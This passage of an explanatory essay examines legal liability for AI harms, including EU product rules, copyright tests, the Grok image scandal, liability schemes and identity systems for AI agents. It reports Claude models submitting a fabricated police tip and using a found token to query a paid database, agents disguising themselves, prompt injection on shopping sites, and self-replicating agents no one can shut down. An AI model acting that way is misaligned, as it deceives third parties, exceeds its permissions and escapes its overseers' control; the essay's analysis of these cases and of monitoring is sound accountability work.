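No user committed a crime in the epilepsy case, since the woman injured only herself. German law punishes negligent injury, but a prosecutor would have to identify an employee who breached a duty of care and show that the breach caused the fall. American prosecutors can charge the company itself, but they would generally have to prove recklessness or something close to it, and one bad answer would rarely be enough to do so.

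### Europe's new rules for defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive starts to apply next week, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If the woman lived in Portugal, she would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning.

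Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. It must also presume one if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

A court also presumes causation when a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the woman need only show that a defect, the causal link, or both are likely for the court to presume them. The company can rebut either presumption. These rules would help her most with why the model gave a dangerous answer, which she couldn't determine from her chat history, and less with what she would have done without that answer.

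The directive also prevents a company from reducing an injured person's compensation by blaming another business, although the person's own fault can still reduce it. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A model built into a commercial product can be a defective component. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but it does not exempt a business that builds such software into a product.

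The directive's introductory text states that information isn't a product, which is the weak point in the case for liability. An Austrian newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company will argue that a medication schedule is information too. The better reply is that the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, whereas the chatbot's own software produced the schedule for a particular patient. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide which argument is right.

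It may also be unclear when a chatbot reached the market. A service that was available before the deadline stays under the 1985 rules unless the company modifies it substantially, and companies update their chatbots often.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and some loss of data. It doesn't cover a lost job, a damaged reputation or money wired to a fraudster. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have helped in such cases. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

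In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the legislators to agree. Industry groups had argued that the proposal duplicated other rules, and the Commission was under pressure to simplify regulation. Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected. The proposal could have helped the applicants whom the recruitment chatbot marked down. Without it, any fault-based claim they bring depends on national rules, which differ in each member state.

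### Copying that the user didn't ask for

A user who asks for a short story may receive paragraphs from a novel she has never read. Copyright infringement generally doesn't require intent, so she could be liable for publishing them. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) argues that this can be unjust because users have no reliable way to check for copying, and offers a mathematical test for protecting them.

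An earlier test, near access-freeness, compares the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the novel. For any one prompt, the chance that the real model produces something substantially similar to the novel must satisfy

P(real model copies) ≤ 2^k × P(safe model copies)

If k is 10, the real model can be at most 1,024 times as likely to copy as the safe model. When the safe model's chance of copying is one in a trillion, the real model's chance is therefore at most about one in a billion. But Cohen proves that a model can pass this test and still let a user recover training text word for word, by combining several prompts to extract text that a single prompt wouldn't.

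The alternative takes the user's whole behaviour into account. It compares the real model with an imaginary "clean room," in which the same user works with a model trained the same way on data without the novel or anything derived from it. A careful user has almost no chance of reproducing the novel in the clean room. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user whose chance of copying in the clean room is at most β has at most a κ chance of copying with the real model. Someone who pastes in a chapter and asks for a copy would also get one in the clean room, so the guarantee doesn't protect that user.

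This is a "but for" test of the training data, and it divides fault sensibly. The user is at fault if they would have copied anyway, and the provider is at fault if only the training data explains the copying. But Cohen proves that differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example, meets this standard only when the data has been cleared of copyrighted duplicates. That isn't realistic for the vast datasets behind the largest models.

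Cohen also proposes an indemnification policy for copying that still occurs. Microsoft has promised since 2023 to cover copyright claims against business customers who use its filters and don't try to infringe. In November 2025, a Munich court similarly held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced after simple prompts.

### The Grok images

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, often by replying publicly to a woman's own post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

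Responsibility was disputed even though the facts were unusually clear. Many requests were public, with the account name beside them, and Elon Musk's companies supplied the model, the chatbot and the network that distributed the pictures. Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. His argument has some force. A person who uses Photoshop for the same purpose can't blame Adobe, and Grok's users likewise knew what they were asking for and could see that the women hadn't agreed.

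Unlike Photoshop, X's tool carries out a typed request in seconds, and X publishes the result under the victim's photograph. X could also stop the practice far more easily than the police could. Prosecuting even 1% of 3 million images would mean 30,000 cases, many against users in other countries, whereas a filter applies to everyone at once. In January X limited the feature to paying users and later restricted edits that put real people in revealing clothing, so it evidently had some control.

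Regulators did not accept that the users' guilt excused the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. California's attorney general ordered xAI, Grok's developer, to stop producing the images. The European Commission opened formal proceedings into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding the feature. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, also opened an investigation into X, but said it couldn't cover images made in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act didn't apply to every kind of chatbot. The Act was written for websites that host other people's posts, whereas the Grok app generates the content itself.

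Legislators have put duties on both users and providers. Britain made it an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent using AI, and proposed another offence of supplying tools designed for the purpose. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate such images, which begins this month, puts the duty on the companies involved. Both the user and the provider can be to blame, and the user's greater guilt is a poor reason to spare a provider that could easily have prevented the harm.

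A provider that has taken reasonable precautions deserves different treatment. Miers told Reason that liability is hard to justify when a company has implemented reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. X would have had a stronger case if users had needed hours of trickery instead of one sentence.

### Paying victims with less proof

Legislators could spare victims some of this work by changing who pays and what victims must prove. The broadest option is strict liability that doesn't require a defect, which many American states apply to blasting with explosives. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed extending it to some harms from advanced AI. The company would pay for these harms however careful it had been, so a court wouldn't have to decide what a reasonable developer does. The victim would still have to prove causation.

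The main objection to strict liability is that a company would pay for its chatbot's mistakes without being rewarded for most of its benefits. If medical answers injure 10 people and help 1,000, it may make business sense to refuse all medical questions, which would hurt people who can't afford a doctor. The reply is that the company can spread the cost among its subscribers. If a chatbot with 100 million subscribers caused 1,000 serious injuries a year, at $500,000 each, full compensation would cost each subscriber $5 a year. This works for a paid service with measurable risks, but poorly for free models. Strict liability is therefore easier to defend for serious physical injuries from commercial chatbots than for every bad answer.

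Under joint liability, if the developer, a modifier and an app company are all at fault, the woman can collect the whole sum from one of them and leave that company to recover the others' shares. She doesn't have to work out how much each contributed, a calculation that can give odd results. Critics object that a rich developer may have to pay for a bankrupt app company's carelessness. That is unfair to the developer, but the alternative is to leave the loss with the woman, who did less to cause it. She must still show that each company she sues is liable for something.

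Market-share liability helps when nobody knows which company made the product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman said she had developed a tumour because her mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, and she couldn't tell whose her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court let her recover from the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it couldn't have supplied her mother.

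The closest AI parallel to the DES cases is that of Deborah Del Mastro, who lost $5,400 to someone using a clone of her daughter's voice. Under market-share liability, a voice-cloning company with 40% of the market would pay $2,160. But DES was essentially the same drug whoever made it, while voice-cloning tools differ in their safeguards against misuse. A company that demands proof of consent would pay as much per customer as one that asks users to tick a box, so it would have little reason to be careful. A court could weight the shares by risk, but it would then need tests and misuse records, and the difficulty of getting those is what made attribution hard in the first place. Open-weight tools also have no sales from which to calculate a market share. The rule is a bad fit for most AI harms, and chatbot users rarely need it because they know which service they used.

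Nuclear law goes furthest in removing the need for attribution. International conventions make a plant's operator liable without fault for a nuclear accident and direct claims to the operator alone, so victims don't have to find out whether a pump supplier or an engineer made the mistake. The operator must carry insurance, but its liability is usually capped in exchange. The United States requires about $500 million of private cover for each large site. If damages exceed that amount, all reactor operators contribute, for a total of roughly $16 billion.

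Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, proposed a similar arrangement in 2024 for catastrophes involving frontier models. The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. This would suit a much larger accident of the same kind as the Hugging Face break-in, because the developer controls the tests and victims can't inspect them. Exclusive liability would be a mistake for ordinary harms, though. The Lyon company that decided to score job applicants would have little reason to test its chatbot if the model's developer always paid.

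Insurers may be reluctant to cover harm caused by AI. Claims Journal reported in July that they were increasingly interested in excluding AI from their policies, and they have little data for pricing catastrophic risks. The same was true of nuclear power in the 1950s, when insurers pooled their money and governments covered part of the risk. Compulsory insurance could also improve safety if insurers inspected developers and charged careless ones more. But if the cap were too low, the public would have to pay for the remaining damage, and insurers that couldn't verify developers' tests would charge them all about the same.

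Open-weight models fit none of these arrangements well. A developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from them and can't count the users, so an insurer couldn't set a premium. Legislators could channel liability to the businesses that host such a model or sell products built on it, which would cover most people who use one through an app. But if the woman with epilepsy had run the model on her own laptop, she would have no such business to sue.

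## AI agents that act and buy for someone else

An AI agent's actions reach other people or organizations, while a chatbot's answer can stay on the user's laptop. The agent's software gives the model a web page or an inbox, the model generates a command such as "click Pay" or "send this message," and the software carries it out. A shop then has an order, a colleague has an email, or a public office has a completed form. Each has a time and a recipient who can keep a copy, so agents' actions create some of the records that generated text lacks. But the record may identify the customer, the agent company or nobody, and it rarely shows who decided what.

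### Buying a printer

Suppose a woman in Ohio asks her Dot, a personal agent from OpenAI, to find a printer under $200 that works with her old laptop. The agent picks one for $180. She pays with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and launched in November for US Pro subscribers.

Constantin (2026) describes the steps in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The woman has already added her card, and before the purchase she reviews the item, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Her approval creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy. The payment network then issues a token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The agent pays with the token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. The network matches the token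 to the card and asks her bank to approve the charge.

| | What it can identify | What its own records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Her bank | The cardholder, whose identity it had to verify; the shop; the amount | Her request and the agent's search |
| The shop | The name and address for delivery; the item; perhaps the agent company | The real card number; what she asked for |
| OpenAI | The account; her request; the agent's steps; her approval | Who was holding the phone, beyond the device check |

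Together, OpenAI, the bank and the shop could reconstruct this sale in more detail than is possible for most in-person purchases. They could still disagree about whether the woman wanted this printer. Suppose it doesn't work with her laptop. The approval record shows that she accepted this model at this price, but not whether the agent had told her it was compatible. OpenAI's log of the conversation could show what the agent told her, but the bank and the shop don't have it.

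She still has her card's protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but this printer isn't defective. The shop may take it back under its own returns policy. If the agent had bought a non-refundable flight for the wrong weekend, she would probably have lost the money.

American law mostly favours the seller when an AI agent buys something for a customer. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that lets software form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. Federal law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but that limit was written to deal with theft, and a customer who uses an agent has given it permission to buy.

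Customers' wishes will be harder to establish once they stop approving each purchase. OpenAI expects users eventually to leave purchases to their agent, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. If the woman had allowed $200 a month for office equipment, the record would show only that the printer fell within that limit. A website could also hide text telling visiting agents to choose its most expensive printer, a trick known as prompt injection, and if that printer cost $199, the purchase would still be within her limit.

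### The parts of an agent's identity

"Know your agent" is a loose name for proposals to identify software agents much as banks identify their customers. One detailed version, published by Tobin South and colleagues in 2025, extends the login standards that many websites already use. It issues separate tokens for the user, the agent and the permission the user gives the agent. A complete scheme would also need logs.

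**The identifier** is a number for one running agent. The model's name is too broad, because thousands of customers may be using the same model at once. Choosing what to number is hard because software can be copied. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) cites research that distinguishes the running instance, the model and the persona as possible boundaries of an AI's identity. If the woman's agent starts five helpers to compare prices, each helper needs its own number, because a shared number would make them look like one agent in five shops at once. Each helper also needs a link to the agent that started it.

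**The credential** ties that number to a person or company that accepts responsibility for the agent. It doesn't have to show the shop who the customer is. OpenAI could certify that it has verified the customer's identity and would give the customer's name to a court.

**The permission** is a signed statement of what the agent may do, for example buy one printer for up to $200 before Friday. The woman's phone signs it with a private key stored on the phone. The permission includes the agent's public key, and the agent signs its order with the matching private key. The shop checks that the woman's key signed the permission and that the order's signature matches the public key in it. A thief who copied the permission couldn't use it without the agent's private key. An order for $250 would fail even if a hidden instruction had fooled the model, because ordinary software does the check.

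A computer can easily enforce a spending limit of $200, but checking that a product "works with my old laptop" requires judgement. Permissions can therefore limit the damage an agent does without ensuring that the customer gets what she wanted.

The logs record the customer's instructions, the pages the agent read and the commands it gave. Signatures can prove which agent placed an order, but an investigator needs the logs to find out why. The logs are also the most intrusive part of the scheme, because an agent with access to someone's email, bank account and calendar leaves a detailed record of that person's life.

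### What current schemes verify

No widely used scheme combines all of this. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign each request it sends to a website, and the website looks up the matching public key at the agent operator's web address. It is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses similar signatures and also lets the shop see whether the agent is there to browse or to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and issues tokens for their purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on the customer's permission. She signs the finished basket if she is present, or signs instructions in advance if she isn't. Coinbase's x402 lets software pay for a web service from a cryptocurrency wallet without opening an account.

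| Scheme | What the recipient can verify | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator's key signed the request | The customer and the permission |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa recognises the agent, and whether it is browsing or paying | Whether the item matches the customer's request |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | That a registered agent is using a token issued for it | The same |
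| AP2 | That the customer signed this basket or these instructions | Whether the agent understood the instructions |
| ChatGPT Wallet | That the payment network issued a valid token after an approval | What the agent told the customer beforehand |
| x402 | That the wallet's key authorised the payment | Who controls the wallet |

In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Until companies agree on one approach, a shop may have to support several, and a small shop will probably use whatever its payment provider offers.

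Agents also need businesses to accept them as customers. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, that United Airlines said it would block them from booking tickets, and that Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too. Other sites block agents by accident. Fraud software, for example, has for years flagged machine-like behaviour at checkout as suspicious. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) asks businesses to make sure that their websites don't inadvertently block agents and that their risk systems recognise legitimate purchases.

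Websites can more easily block agents that identify themselves, which gives some operators a reason to disguise theirs. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had passed itself off as an ordinary person using the Chrome browser. A customer is better served by a disguised agent that completes the purchase than by an identified one that the shop blocks. A signature standard is therefore more likely to spread if websites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

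### The false tip in Philadelphia

An agent can also act without a customer or a payment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several such cases, including one where a Claude model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it submitted a form on a police website about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, and added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty.

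The model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out sending forms. Anthropic believes that the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The police pointed out that the tip still looked as if it came from a person who knew something about a murder.

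Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no investigator spent time on it. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened. The police say Anthropic notified them nine days later, on 7 October, while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. By the police's date, the whole delay was 81 days, most of which passed before Anthropic noticed the submission.

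Logs offered the best chance of shortening those 72 days. Anthropic ran the test and could later quote what the model had written, so it had a record but didn't review it promptly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, so a transcript could go unreviewed.

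Reading all of an agent's transcripts afterward is possible but slow. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after several Claude models had gained access to outside systems, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. That search was for serious break-ins, and a false tip could easily seem minor by comparison. A simpler precaution would have been to have software pause the agent before it submitted any form to an outside website and ask an employee to check, who could have read this tip in seconds. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all of the reported cases in testing, and has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

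If the model's requests had carried a signed identifier from Anthropic, the police website could have warned the company by rejecting the tip or automatically sending a notice. Either might have cut the delay to a day. But the website would have needed software to check signatures and send notices. Without it, the tip would still have been marked as spam and the signature would have gone unread.

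The other two parts would have helped less. A credential naming an accountable person adds little when the operator is already a known company. A signed permission could have prevented the tip, but only if it had excluded form submissions, and an employee who forgot to exclude them in the instructions would probably have forgotten to do so in the permission too. A safer design would start with an agent that can only read pages and require a person to add each further power.

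None of this would have affected the nine days between discovery and notification. A legal deadline could have, but New York's 72-hour deadline doesn't take effect until January, and a false tip that hurt nobody probably wouldn't count as an incident under that law. A duty to tell the recipient quickly would be more useful than another report to a regulator, because the recipient may be acting on false information.

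A valid credential shows that somebody issued permission, but not that whoever uses it was meant to have it. Bot Mutiny reports that in another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 found a token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query, for free, a database that the agency charged for. The agency's system let the requests through because the token was valid. Tying the token to one particular agent's key would have prevented this.

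### Agents that nobody answers for

Philadelphia's police could deal with Anthropic once they knew it was involved, but an agent built on a downloaded model may have no company behind it, no signature and no logs. If the agent shops with its user's card, the bank can still identify the cardholder. If it sends an anonymous tip or posts comments, the recipient may have only an internet address, which can belong to a shared network or a service that hides the user's location.

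Hu and Rong discuss a more extreme case, in which an agent runs on infrastructure that no single company controls. They describe an "accountability gap," where nobody can find a person to hold responsible, and an "incapacitation gap," where the authorities can find the person but punishing them doesn't stop the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, which kept running after a court sent one of its developers to prison.

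Hu and Rong's main AI example is Spore.fun, a project whose agents run on a decentralised network of rented machines. The processors seal off each agent's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and use the money to pay for computing power. When the market value of an agent's token passes a threshold, the agent creates offspring with slightly altered settings. Hu and Rong report five generations of agents and say that the people who launched the first ones can't inspect them, seize their funds or shut them down.

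Training can be spread out in the same way. Hu and Rong cite two examples. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained with reinforcement learning on a global network that anyone could join, and volunteers pre-trained Covenant-72B over the public internet. A check on a cloud company's largest customers could miss a project with many small contributors.

An identifier for such an agent is easy to create but almost useless for finding its owner. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives agents an entry in a public register and lets others rate their work. A customer can see whether a registered agent has done good work before, but the entry may lead only to a wallet whose owner is unknown. If the agent cheats someone, its owner can register another agent.

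Hu and Rong conclude that lawmakers should rely less on rules for people and more on limits built into the infrastructure. A network could run only cryptographically verified agents, cap the resources agents use, or require them to disclose certain information. These limits work even when no one can identify an agent's owner.

That is a good argument for technical limits, but somebody still has to obey the law. The people who write the software for these networks may have started because they wanted agents without limits. A government would have to persuade or compel them to include limits, and others could copy the software and remove the restrictions. Hu and Rong accept that their approach moves the demand to the people who build the infrastructure. They also want those people's decisions to be legitimate, transparent and open to challenge, which is difficult if a handful of programmers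 make them.

The claim that nobody can be responsible is also too strong for most current cases. Somebody wrote the first Spore.fun agents and chose to launch them, and a court could ask whether releasing agents with no off switch was careless. It becomes harder to argue that this person is responsible after several generations of altered copies.

Ordinary law has more influence over decentralised systems than Hu and Rong sometimes suggest. They cite a study which found that sanctions sharply reduced the money passing through Tornado Cash because intermediaries complied, even though the contracts kept running. So a government that can't stop an agent may still be able to make it much less useful.

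### Hosts, payment services and websites

Regulators could therefore put duties on the businesses an agent depends on. Each can control a different part of what the agent does.

Hosts can turn off the machine an agent runs on. A law could require a cloud company to keep a customer's verified name, accept reports of harmful agents and act on them within a set time. This would cover many agents in ordinary data centres, but not an agent on somebody's laptop. It would do less on a decentralised network, where an agent can move to another machine after one owner disconnects it, and where an owner who can't see inside a sealed processor may not know what to disconnect.

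How much privacy customers lose depends on what the host has to monitor. Keeping a name on record and answering complaints is a modest duty, but scanning every customer's agent for signs of wrongdoing would expose business plans and private correspondence to a company that had no other reason to read them.

**Payment services** already identify customers, so duties on them would cost less to add. Card networks could refuse tokens to unregistered agents, and cryptocurrency exchanges could check agents' wallets when someone converts coins into ordinary money. But an agent that earns coins and spends them on computing power may never need an exchange. Payment controls also can't stop an agent from sending a false tip, because sending one requires no payment.

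The more serious objection to payment rules is that Visa and Mastercard would largely decide whose agents could shop if every shop accepted only agents registered with them. A student who has written a free shopping agent for blind users can't negotiate with them directly, as OpenAI can. A regulator could require the two companies to publish their criteria, give reasons for each refusal and allow an independent appeal. It could also exempt agents that only fill in the basket and leave the user to place the order, since the user is then an ordinary customer.

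Website operators know best what a particular action on their site could do. A news site has little reason to identify an agent that reads one article, while a land registry has good reason to identify anyone who wants to transfer a house. A rule that requires more proof as the possible harm increases would avoid burdening harmless uses. For example, a public office could let unidentified agents read its pages but require a signature before they submit most forms.

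Websites that check agents can also abuse their power to refuse them. Amazon sells its own shopping assistant, so it has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out, apart from any security concerns. Airlines and banks may prefer that customers don't compare prices automatically. A law that requires websites to check agents should therefore also limit when a dominant website may refuse an agent that has identified itself and follows the rules.

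Privacy is a problem even when websites act in good faith. One permanent number for each agent would let websites link a customer's visits across sites, much as a user number in every output would link a person's writing. The agent company can prevent most of this by giving each website a different number and keeping to itself which customer each number belongs to.

Identity checks don't work well for police tip lines, which depend on witnesses who are afraid to give their names. Some researchers propose "personhood credentials," which let people prove they are human without revealing their identity. But witnesses without a credential might give up on reporting, and a person could lend theirs to an agent. A tip line could instead keep accepting unsigned messages and return any message signed by an agent to the company that operates the agent. This wouldn't stop someone from using a home-made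 agent to flood the police with false tips. But it could have caught the July tip, because Anthropic had no reason to hide its test and could have had the agent sign the form.
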